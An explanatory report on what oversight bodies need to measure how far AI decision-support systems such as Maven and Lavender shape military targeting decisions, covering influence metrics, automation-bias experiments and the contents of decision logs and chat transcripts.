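# What an Oversight Body Must Be Able to See to Judge AI's Influence on Military Decisions

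## How AI enters military decisions and who reviews them

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and gives recommendations, rankings or assessments to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces have used such tools for decades. The older ones follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always produces the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. Several armed forces now use these newer systems to help choose what to attack.

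Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and strike targets with no further human intervention. With decision-support systems, a human formally decides, and partly for that reason diplomats and lawyers have paid them less attention. A signature on a strike order shows who approved the strike but not the software's influence, which is the difference between the decision people made with the AI and the one they would have made without it. Outsiders can rarely see that difference. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that it is hard to determine a system's precise role in a particular use of force without privileged access. Oversight bodies, the institutions outside the chain of command that review military conduct, have the job of getting that access.

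### The targeting cycle

The steps from finding a possible target to assessing the damage afterwards make up the targeting cycle. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divide it into six phases, which staffs repeat continuously and often run in parallel:

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and may delegate the authority to approve them.
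2. Staff develop targets. They break an enemy system, such as an air-defence network, into components and single objects, work out what striking each would achieve, and rank them.
3. Specialists compare the available weapons and other capabilities with each target.
4. The commander decides, and assigns forces.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed the next round.

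The time this takes depends on the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners already know about and can schedule, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, and leaves far less time for checking.

Software can contribute to nearly every phase, but it has the most room to do so in the second phase. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) separates intelligence processing from target nomination. Intelligence processing combines sources. In one commercial platform the paper describes, image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings in satellite pictures while language models search text for names, places and intentions. Target nomination proposes a specific object or person to strike. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a label reading "missile storage" on a satellite image proposes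 no attack, yet everyone who works on that building afterwards starts from the label.

AI then ranks the targets, proposes a weapon, and estimates the expected damage to the target and to nearby civilians. All these outputs count as recommendations because each is meant to guide a decision. AI may also be starting to provide legal advice, which doctrine assigns to a military lawyer on the commander's staff. According to the Brennan Center, American forces reportedly used AI in Iran to evaluate whether strikes were lawful.

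### Why approval at the last step shows so little

Suppose, with invented figures, that software screens 10,000 buildings in a province, flags 200 as possible military sites and ranks them. The staff have time to examine only the top 50, and the commander approves 45. Although humans chose every target and rejected five of the software's proposals, nobody looked at the 9,800 unflagged buildings, and the commander never saw the 150 flagged buildings ranked below the top 50. With a different ranking, the same commander, just as careful, might have approved 45 other buildings. The 90% approval rate does not show whether the review was sound, because it could come from a diligent staff with a good tool or an exhausted staff with a bad one.

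*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) questions whether operators exercise meaningful control when they approve a system's final output without examining the data, assumptions or intermediate steps. Time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, make this problem worse. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that nominated suspected members of Palestinian armed groups in Gaza as targets. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) cites reporting by +972 Magazine that intelligence officers spent around 20 seconds on each nomination, often confirming only that the target was male. The reporting relies on officers' accounts to journalists, and nobody has published the records that would show how typical the 20 seconds were.

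Junior analysts also filter the options that reach commanders, and commanders approved shortlists drawn up by others long before AI. Human filtering also goes badly wrong. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State Department and the Department of Defense on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that civilian casualties in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. A large influence on a decision is not in itself a fault, since a system can also steer staff away from a mistaken target. But while an investigator can ask an analyst why she left a building off the list, reviewing the same omission by software requires someone to have kept the inputs, the version and the output.

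### The Maven Smart System

The US military's most prominent decision-support system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2010s effort to help analysts get through huge volumes of drone video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, believed from the start that humans must make the final targeting decisions, as Cullen (2026) recounts in *Rules of engagement*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Department of Defense policy still requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

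The government owns Maven. The platform gathers intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps in one place, as Terrill (2026) describes in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. According to Defense One, Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses strike damage. It is therefore used in phases two, three and six of the cycle, both before and after the commander's decision. Maven also has several parts, including single-purpose models that detect objects in imagery, so a question about its role in a strike may have several answers.

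Use of Maven has grown quickly. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Department of Defense, said in September 2026 that it had gone from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Far less has been published about its accuracy. Just Security reports that in early testing Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. Those tests are weak evidence of how accurate today's models are.

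Maven became widely known with the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and which the United States named Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the force had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 6 April the total had passed 13,000, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Much of the press credited Maven with the opening pace, and Just Security cites a reported tenfold increase over the number of targets staffs could process before Maven.

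The count alone does not support that conclusion. The planning took place before those 24 hours, so the rate of one target every 86 seconds does not show how quickly targets were chosen. *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in the same briefing Caine described "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" against this set of targets, and mentioned hundreds of preplanned ones. Analysts may have listed many of the 1,000 targets well before any AI ranked them. Software may also have proposed, reordered or matched weapons to a good part of them. Only a record of when each target was added to the list, and who or what proposed it, could establish the proportions.

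It is not even clear which AI model recommends targets. In March The Decoder summarised reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was embedded in Maven. According to those reports, the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates, ranked the targets and recommended weapons, taking into account stock levels and past performance. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, described a narrower role for Claude, as an add-on that helps the other modules work together and makes them easier to use but has no direct part in recommending targets.

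In June, the Department of Defense credited a different company's model, xAI's Grok, with increasing operational efficiency. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued in Mississippi to shut down gas turbines that power data centres for xAI. The Justice Department moved to intervene and have the case dismissed, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, submitted a sworn declaration in support, which Gungor (2026) quotes in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*. Stanley stated that "MSS frontier workflows" had enabled American forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. He said this showed the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that the government's version of Grok provided.

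In his sworn declaration, Stanley credited the strikes to Maven workflows and the efficiency to Grok, but the quoted passages don't tie Grok to the choice of any target. "Frontier" in this industry usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models, so the phrase could also cover Claude. Stanley listed targeting among the uses of Grok within Maven, along with intelligence, readiness and recruitment, but as Spill pointed out, he gave no dates for its deployment. He also had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok, since the government was defending xAI's power supply. The declaration is good evidence that Grok was inside Maven by mid-June, but weak evidence of what any model contributed in the war's first four days.

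### Who can review these decisions

Oversight here means review from outside the chain of command. It excludes a command's investigation of its own strike, such as the Department of Defense's internal inquiry into the bombing of a school in Minab on the war's first day, which O'Connor noted was still unpublished in late November 2026. The five main kinds of outside reviewer differ most in what happens after they find something.

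An inspector general works inside a government department but independently of its commanders. Congress created one for the Department of Defense. Inspectors general audit programmes, investigate misconduct, refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, and report to both the department's head and Congress. They can recommend changes but not order them. The same is true of national audit offices such as the American Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Its auditors examine whether a programme follows the rules and does what the department promised, publish recommendations, and track whether officials act on them.

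A legislature has more power. Its committees can hold hearings, and the chamber can rewrite the law or refuse to fund a system. In May and June 2026, American senators introduced bills on military AI that cover testing, training, human control and record-keeping. But legislators act when doing so wins votes, and responding to a classified failure wins few.

A court can bind the government, but only if somebody brings a case and judges agree to hear it. American judges have been very reluctant to review targeting. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed claims over the 1998 missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, ruling that the choice of a military target is a political question. Independent commissions review some of what courts do not. A government or parliament appoints each commission for a single matter, as the Dutch did over their air force's 2015 bombing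 of Hawija in Iraq, and the mandate sets its powers. Its findings are usually not binding, though ministers can find a detailed public account hard to ignore.

Classification limits what all of these reviewers can see. The United States sorts secret information into three levels according to the harm officials expect from disclosure: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A security clearance is a finding, after a background check, that a person may receive information up to a given level. To see a particular file, the holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that an official task requires the information, and the people who control the information usually judge whether it does. Until October 2026, for example, the Marine Corps' licence for Maven covered only certain commands, and only on the military's Secret-level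 network, according to Terrill. An auditor with a Top Secret clearance would still have needed an account and a reason that the system's owners accepted. Special access programmes and originator control restrict access further.

A reviewer should ask for different evidence when overseeing a system than when investigating a single strike. Overseeing a system means judging whether it should be in service at all, which depends on how often and under what conditions it makes mistakes, whether users rely on it too heavily, and whether an update made it worse. This requires test results, version histories, training records, and statistics over thousands of recommendations, including those that people rejected. Investigating a strike requires the system version running at the time, its input data, its recommendation, what the screen showed, and a record of who did what in the minutes that followed.

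Investigations of individual strikes and reviews of overall performance cannot replace each other. If a system were wrong about 1% of targets, 13,000 strikes would include about 130 mistakes. An investigator looking at any one of them might reasonably blame a stale photograph or a tired officer, because the pattern would appear only in the totals. But a low overall error rate would not explain a death to the family of someone killed in one of those 130 strikes. Strike investigations also have the shorter deadline, because the system keeps changing. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said that operational users "reconstruct" the process they receive to improve it. That may well be good for the users, but an investigator who arrives six months later may see a different workflow from the one that produced the recommendation.

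## Measuring how far an AI recommendation changed a decision

Reviewers of a single strike and reviewers of a whole system both need a measurable definition of influence. Influence is counterfactual because it compares a decision made with the AI to the same decision made without it, and only one of them ever happens. For one target, the yes-or-no question is whether the same staff, with the same intelligence, time and orders, would have approved the strike if nobody had run the software. Over many targets, influence is the percentage of decisions that would have come out differently without the software.

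Official assurances rarely address how far an AI recommendation changed a decision. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions". That may well be true, but it would also be true if commanders had taken every target from a machine's list and never changed one. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026).

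An approval rate is the share of recommendations that people approve, and it doesn't show what they would have chosen without them. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), an experiment with airline pilots, participants had to decide where to divert a flight, and one group worked without AI. In one scenario the AI favoured Casablanca, but almost all the pilots without AI chose Casablanca too, so the recommendation seems to have changed almost nothing. In another, pilots who saw a recommendation were six times as likely as the group without AI to choose Hanover without considering the traffic there, which the researchers counted as over-reliance. The experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

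### Counting switches

Researchers who study people working with AI often estimate the missing decision by collecting it in advance. A reviewer judges each case blind, then sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes the first judgement. This yields four ratios:

- Agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's answer ÷ all cases
- Switch rate = initial disagreements in which the reviewer moved to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements
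- Correct-switch rate = moves to a right AI answer ÷ initial disagreements in which the AI was right
- Wrong-switch rate = moves to a wrong AI answer ÷ initial disagreements in which the AI was wrong

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the switch rate to measure overall reliance and the wrong-switch rate to measure over-reliance. It measures under-reliance as the share of cases in which the AI was right and the user refused to switch.

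In an invented example, reviewers decide whether each of 200 possible targets is a lawful military target before seeing the AI's answers. Their decisions match the AI's in 140 cases and differ in 60. After seeing the AI's answers, they switch in 45 of those 60. Final agreement is 92.5% (185 of 200), and the switch rate is 75% (45 of 60). The AI changed 22.5% of all the decisions (45 of 200).

Reviewers in another unit might agree with the AI from the start in 185 cases and never switch in the other 15. Their final agreement would also be 92.5%, but the AI would have changed none of their decisions. An overseer who sees only final decisions cannot tell these two units apart.

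The switch rate doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. For that, somebody has to establish what each target really was. Suppose that investigators do so for the 60 disagreements:

| | Reviewer switched | Reviewer kept own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Reviewer was right | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Before seeing the AI's answers, the reviewers were right in 24 of the 60 cases. Afterwards they were right in 39, having switched to the right answer in 30 and kept it in nine. That was slightly better than the software, which was right in 36. Measured by accuracy, the AI helped. But in 15 cases a reviewer gave up a right answer. The wrong-switch rate was 15 out of 24, or 62.5%, against a correct-switch rate of 30 out of 36, or 83%. The reviewers were only somewhat better at telling good advice from bad than if they had switched indiscriminately.

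Reporting a net gain of 15 right answers also gives every mistake the same weight, though some targeting mistakes are worse than others. If 12 of the 15 wrong switches turned a "no" into a "yes", the software led its users to approve 12 attacks on things that were not military targets. The 30 correct switches might include 20 that called off such attacks, or none. An overseer should therefore count switches towards a strike separately from switches away from one.

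Small samples also make the wrong-switch rate hard to estimate. With only 24 cases in which the reviewer started out right, a measured rate of 62.5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. A unit whose staff rarely disagree with the software would need thousands of blind judgements to estimate its rate with confidence.

### Weight of advice

Some recommendations are numbers, such as the expected civilian deaths from a strike. Agreement and switching fit these badly, because people often move part of the way. Psychologists who study how people take advice use a ratio instead:

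Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it entirely. Suppose an analyst expects 12 civilian deaths, the software estimates 4, and the analyst settles on 6. The weight is (6 − 12) ÷ (4 − 12), or 0.75. If the rules require a more senior commander to decide on any strike with more than 10 expected deaths, the software has also changed who decides. A weight of 0.25 would have been enough to do this, because it would have lowered the estimate to 10.

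The ratio is undefined when the two estimates start out equal. Averages also hide differences between analysts. An average weight of 0.5 could come from analysts who all compromise halfway, or from a staff in which half ignore the software and half copy it. An overseer would want to find those who copy it, which requires individual figures.

### Influence that switch counts miss

Blind judgements only cover the cases that reviewers receive, and in many workflows the software has already selected those cases. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) separates automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, from workflows in which the alternatives never appear. In the previous section's invented province, nobody looked at the 9,800 unflagged buildings, so nobody could change their judgement about them. To measure the effect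 of the software's selection, analysts would have to search a random sample of the province without the software and compare their list with the software's.

An AI recommendation can also matter when it confirms what the reviewer already thought. Staff who would have ordered another satellite pass may decide not to if the recommendation matches their view. A count of how often reviewers switched their decisions after seeing the recommendation would not include this case.

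A blind-first test probably understates influence, because people who have committed to an answer tend to defend it, and in live use the recommendation usually comes first. Being watched may also lower the measured influence. In the online experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who had reason to care how their use of AI looked to others followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew the AI was 85% accurate. When they rejected its advice, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. An officer who knows that an inspector is tracking their decisions may likewise reject more recommendations than usual.

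An overseer can avoid some of this with a comparison group, as in the pilot study. Some teams, chosen at random, get the recommendations, and the rest work on the same material without them. The difference between the two groups' decisions is the AI's influence. Nobody has to give an answer before seeing the recommendation, so the teams with AI work as they normally would. A force can hardly run such a trial on live strikes, but it can use past cases.

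Replays can also be used for reliance drills, which test whether people notice mistakes in AI-generated advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes these drills with a worked example from healthcare. A targeting version would mix deliberately wrong recommendations into a set of old cases and count how many the staff catch. A major advantage is that the organisers already know the right answers, which in war often take months to find out. Drills must stay out of the live queue, because staff could act on a wrong recommendation they failed to catch.

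Any test an overseer chooses has to use the same screens that operators use. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that gave direct recommendations with one that only supplied analysis and one that argued the opposing case. People agreed with the AI and switched to its answer most often when it gave recommendations, whether it performed well or poorly. The AI that argued the opposing case reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more good advice. A contractor could therefore change a system's influence by redesigning its interface, without changing the model.

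### Experiments with military personnel

For years the claim that soldiers defer to machines rested mostly on studies of civilians. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer to the military case with a survey experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024, though their participants were 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Automation bias was highest among people with a little familiarity with AI, a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

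In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with ten or seven seconds per image and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the participant could revise their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the teammate had been extensively tested.

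The researchers measured automation bias on the five easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these AI-advised trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so this mistake was impossible. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. An oversight body that relied on the first pair of figures would underestimate the problem by about half.

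The denominator causes more trouble in the other result, that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The paper describes this as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machine advice, and reports that it was far more common than automation bias. It also states that the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the trial counts suggest otherwise. The 236 cadets each judged five easier images and got AI advice in about 44% of trials, or roughly 520 trials, and the analysis covers 516. Nearly every AI-advised trial therefore seems to be included, even those in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet had no reason to switch. If so, the real rate of aversion is much lower than 44%.

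The finding about automation bias looks sturdier, though its cause is less certain. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training could reduce the risk, but the researchers did not randomly assign training. In the practice rounds, a two-way choice in which guessing gives 50%, cadets also scored 77% while the public scored 52%, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The gap remained, however, after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They acknowledge that the design tested only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert.

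The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Relying on the description of testing is sensible if it is accurate, but a vendor could increase a system's influence by exaggerating how well it had been tested.

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026), the largest study of serving personnel, points further away from automation bias. It reports two experiments that tested a replica of an AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky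 writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for repeating the assumption without testing it. He also warns against relying too much on one study.

His criticism is fair, and an oversight body shouldn't presume that staff rubber-stamp whatever the machine proposes. But the main comparison, between advice from a machine and advice from a person, shows only that the machine had less influence than an intelligence officer would have had. Its influence could still have been large, because people can defer too readily to both.

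These experiments also leave out career risk and fatigue. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that commanders who trust their own judgement and get it wrong may look negligent, whereas those who followed an AI can say in their defence that they used the most advanced tool available. Survey participants have no such reason to defer. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) adds that language models present even wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, which makes errors harder to spot. Several paragraphs of such prose are much harder to doubt than a friend-or-foe label on an aircraft. The paper also notes that stress and time pressure make people more prone to bias.

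Rejecting a system's output is not always good either. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A low switch rate on that ship would have looked reassuring before the shootdown.

### Review time and the Lavender dispute

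When nobody recorded a first judgement, overseers often use review time instead. If a force approved 1,000 targets in a day, the pace at which the Iran war opened, one approver working all 24 hours would have 86 seconds per target. Ten teams sharing the work would have about 14 minutes per target.

The 14 minutes is an average, and very different practices could produce it. Ten teams have 14,400 minutes between them in a day. If planners had vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets months earlier, the teams might spend one minute confirming each of those and 68 minutes on each of the 200 new ones. Or they might spend 17 minutes on each of the 800 and four on each of the 200. Only times for individual targets would show how the teams had divided their time.

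How quickly someone decides also doesn't show how far a recommendation influenced them. In the experiment on image concerns, faster decisions tended to be better, because extra effort on that task brought little. An analyst may spend an hour on a recommendation and still defer to it. Review time is most useful as an upper limit on how much checking was possible. Nobody can read three intelligence reports in 20 seconds, so a reviewer whose log shows 20 seconds can't have read them during the review.

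The figure of 20 seconds comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article on Lavender for +972 Magazine. He reported that early in the Gaza war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and personally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure the target was male. Another, identified only as B., said "just a few seconds" (quoted in Common Dreams).

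What the officers checked matters more here than how long they took. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* reports that Lavender marked more than 30,000 people and was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean some 3,000 people were marked by mistake. Checking a target's sex can catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man wrongly marked as a militant, even if the officer spends 20 minutes on the check instead of 20 seconds.

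The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a published reply to the Guardian, the IDF says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of people eligible for attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and staff to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

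These accounts conflict less than they seem, since the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did in particular weeks. A rule requiring an independent examination doesn't prove that anyone carried one out. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

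With that access, an investigator could look beyond timing and ask analysts to judge a random sample of the names Lavender marked, mixed with names it did not, from the underlying intelligence and without knowing which were marked. If the analysts confirmed far fewer of the marked names than the officers had approved, that would be strong evidence that the software, or the pressure to approve its output, had driven the approvals. The test would still work years later if someone had kept the intelligence as it stood at the time.

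### Information each measure requires

The reviewer's own first judgement is the item investigators can least often recover afterwards, because it exists only if somebody asked for it before the recommendation appeared. Investigators also need the original recommendation, because a later re-run may not reproduce what the staff saw. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs from small changes in input.

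Telling correct switches from wrong ones also requires finding out afterwards what was hit. The United States has become less able to do this. According to Military Times, the Department of Defense's inspector general reported in May 2026 that funding had ended for a platform that manages data on civilian harm.

| Measure | Information an oversight body needs |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Every recommendation, including the rejected ones, and the final decision on each |
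| Switch rate | The same, plus each reviewer's judgement before seeing the recommendation |
| Correct and wrong switches | The same, plus an independent finding of what each target was, including targets that nobody struck |
| Weight of advice | The person's first estimate, the software's estimate and the person's final estimate, for each case |
| Influence through filtering | The full set of candidates before the software ranked or removed any, and the results of a search without the software |
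| Comparison with a group without AI | Both groups' decisions on the same cases, what each group could see, and how the organisers assigned people to groups |
| Reliance drill | The planted errors, how many the staff caught, and whether they knew that a drill was under way |
| Review time | When each reviewer opened and decided each case, what they consulted in between, how many people shared the work, and any earlier vetting of the target |

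## Records of recommendations and human responses

An oversight body can measure AI's influence on a decision only if someone recorded the recommendation and the human response at the time. An access right, which is a legal entitlement to obtain records, systems, premises or testimony, doesn't help if nobody made that record. The body needs a decision log, a time-stamped account of what went into the system, what it recommended, what the users saw and what they did.

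Two accounts of the school bombing in Minab show why an oversight body needs these records. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a Guardian article that blames old information. The school had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and "people failed to update a database" on which Maven relied. Just Security cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, and notes that officials have not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. The people who approved the strike may not have known that the data was old if the Guardian article is right, but the later reporting implies that somebody knew and went ahead. A log could settle this if it recorded the date of the database entry, the text of any warning, the names of those whose screens displayed it, and what they did next.

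### The contents of a decision log

Suppose a system labels a warehouse as a missile store at 02:14, gives the label a confidence score of 0.82 and ranks the warehouse seventh among 60 proposed targets. An officer approves the target, a military lawyer raises no objection, and aircraft destroy the warehouse before dawn. Six months later, an inspector general asks how much the software influenced the decision to strike.

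The examiners start with the images, intelligence reports and database entries that the system used, each with its date. With these inputs, they can check whether the evidence supported the label and ask analysts who never saw the recommendation to judge the same evidence. Without the inputs, they have to work from the databases as they stand six months later. If staff corrected the warehouse's entry the day after the strike, the system's label will look inexplicable, even though it was a reasonable reading of the incorrect entry. A log can refer to each file instead of storing a copy, as long as nobody deletes or overwrites the file.

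A platform like Maven combines several models and has settings that users can change, so the version entry for each recommendation has to record the models and settings used. The entry would show whether Claude, Grok or some other model produced the recommendation. Examiners also need it to find out whether mistakes became more common after an update. Without it, a contractor can truthfully report that today's model passes a test that the model in use when the recommendation was made would have failed.

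The system's full output includes the score and rank as well as the label. Given thousands of scores, examiners can check whether they match how often the labels prove correct. If 1,000 labels scored about 0.8 and later evidence confirmed only 550 of them, staff who relied on the score trusted it too much. The log should also record the threshold, which is the score below which the system shows nothing, along with who set it and when. Examiners can use the ranks to see how far down the queue the staff got, and so how much its order mattered.

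A log needs to include rejected targets as well as those struck. These are the candidates that the software dropped, such as a second warehouse with a score of 0.58, and the ones that people turned down. A log of strikes alone has an approval rate of 100%, however many recommendations the staff rejected. An examiner could use it to judge whether the warehouse that was struck was a lawful target, but couldn't tell what else the officer might have chosen.

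The officer may have seen much less than the system produced, or seen it in a different form. The score of 0.82 may have appeared as a green badge reading "high". The estimate of civilians nearby may have been in a tab that the officer never opened, and a warning about the age of the image may have reached the analyst's screen but not the commander's. A saved copy of the screen, or enough data for engineers to rebuild it, lets examiners judge what the officer could reasonably have known. Without either, the contractor can say that the information was available and the officer can say that it wasn't visible, and both may be right.

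A person needed only four clicks to take a target from identification to destruction in Maven, according to a New Yorker report that Small Wars Journal cites. A log of those clicks would show who approved what and when, but little about how carefully. Examiners also need to know which files each user opened between clicks, and for how long. Every entry needs a named user, because if a night shift shares one login, examiners can't tell whom to question. The clocks that stamp the entries also have to agree. If one runs three minutes slow, an intelligence report it stamps 02:15 actually arrived at 02:18, and the log would wrongly show that an officer who gave approval at 02:16 already had the report.

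An override is a decision to reject or change a recommendation. If an officer rejects a warehouse as a target, the word "rejected" in the log doesn't show whether she saw delivery vans in the yard or had run out of aircraft. Only the vans would point to an error that the system's testers should hear about. The log therefore needs to include her reason, entered when she makes the decision, because reasons given after a bad outcome tend to fit the outcome.

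The legal entry should record the question the lawyer received, the material the lawyer saw, including any estimate of civilian deaths, the advice, and when it was given. In the earlier example, an analyst expected 12 civilian deaths and software estimated four. A lawyer who saw only the software's estimate would have been advising on a strike expected to kill a third as many civilians. The entry should also identify any part that software drafted. Without these details, "the lawyers approved" could mean anything from an hour's argument to an automated check.

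The log also needs the strike assessment: what the weapon hit, what the target turned out to be, and whom the strike harmed. Without it, nobody can tell good recommendations from bad ones. The entry must identify who or what made the assessment, because Maven also assesses strike damage and may repeat a mistake from its own recommendation. Assessments change as evidence arrives, so the log should keep the first version alongside later ones.

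These entries will usually come from several systems, so each recommendation needs an identifier that stays with it from the first label to the final assessment. If the imagery archive, the targeting platform and the legal office number their files separately, examiners may have every document and still be unable to prove which ones relate to the warehouse.

### Prompts and chat transcripts

The record for a language model has to be fuller, because the user helps to produce the recommendation. It has to include the prompt, which is the text the user sends to the model. An officer who asks "What is this building?" may get a different answer from one who asks for evidence that the building is a missile store. If the log keeps only the answer, the second officer's suspicion looks like independent advice from the model.

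The transcript should cover the whole conversation, including answers that the user discarded. If someone asks the same question five times and keeps the fifth answer, an examiner who sees only that answer can't tell that the user chose it over four others. The record should also include the standing instructions that the developer or the department gives the model, the documents the model retrieved, and any searches it ran. The standing instructions can change every answer without appearing on the user's screen.

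Chatbot transcripts are also easier to lose than targeting records. An officer can work through a problem with a general-purpose chatbot and type only the conclusion into the targeting platform, whose log would then record the idea as the officer's own. This could happen, for example, on GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense's platform for commercial language models.

Some in Congress already expect the department to be able to study prompts. Section 1643 of the Senate's defence authorization bill for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require yearly briefings on GenAI.mil until 2029, including an "analysis of the sophistication of user-submitted inputs". They would also report how often users send follow-up questions and how sessions divide among functions such as planning and acquisition. The briefings are meant to measure the workforce's skill with AI, and would give the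 committees totals rather than transcripts. But if the department can count follow-up questions across its workforce, it would find it hard to argue that keeping records of the AI conversations that contributed to a strike is technically impossible.

### Retention duties that already apply

American law already requires agencies to keep some of these records. The Federal Records Act of 1950 covers the Department of Defense. House Oversight Democrats (2026) describe the Act as meant to ensure that agencies create, preserve and manage records of their work and decisions. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, has told agencies to keep records of AI use and its results when staff rely on the AI in making a decision, use it for official business, or incorporate it into an agency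 system. Agencies themselves decide when a use has gone beyond personal convenience.

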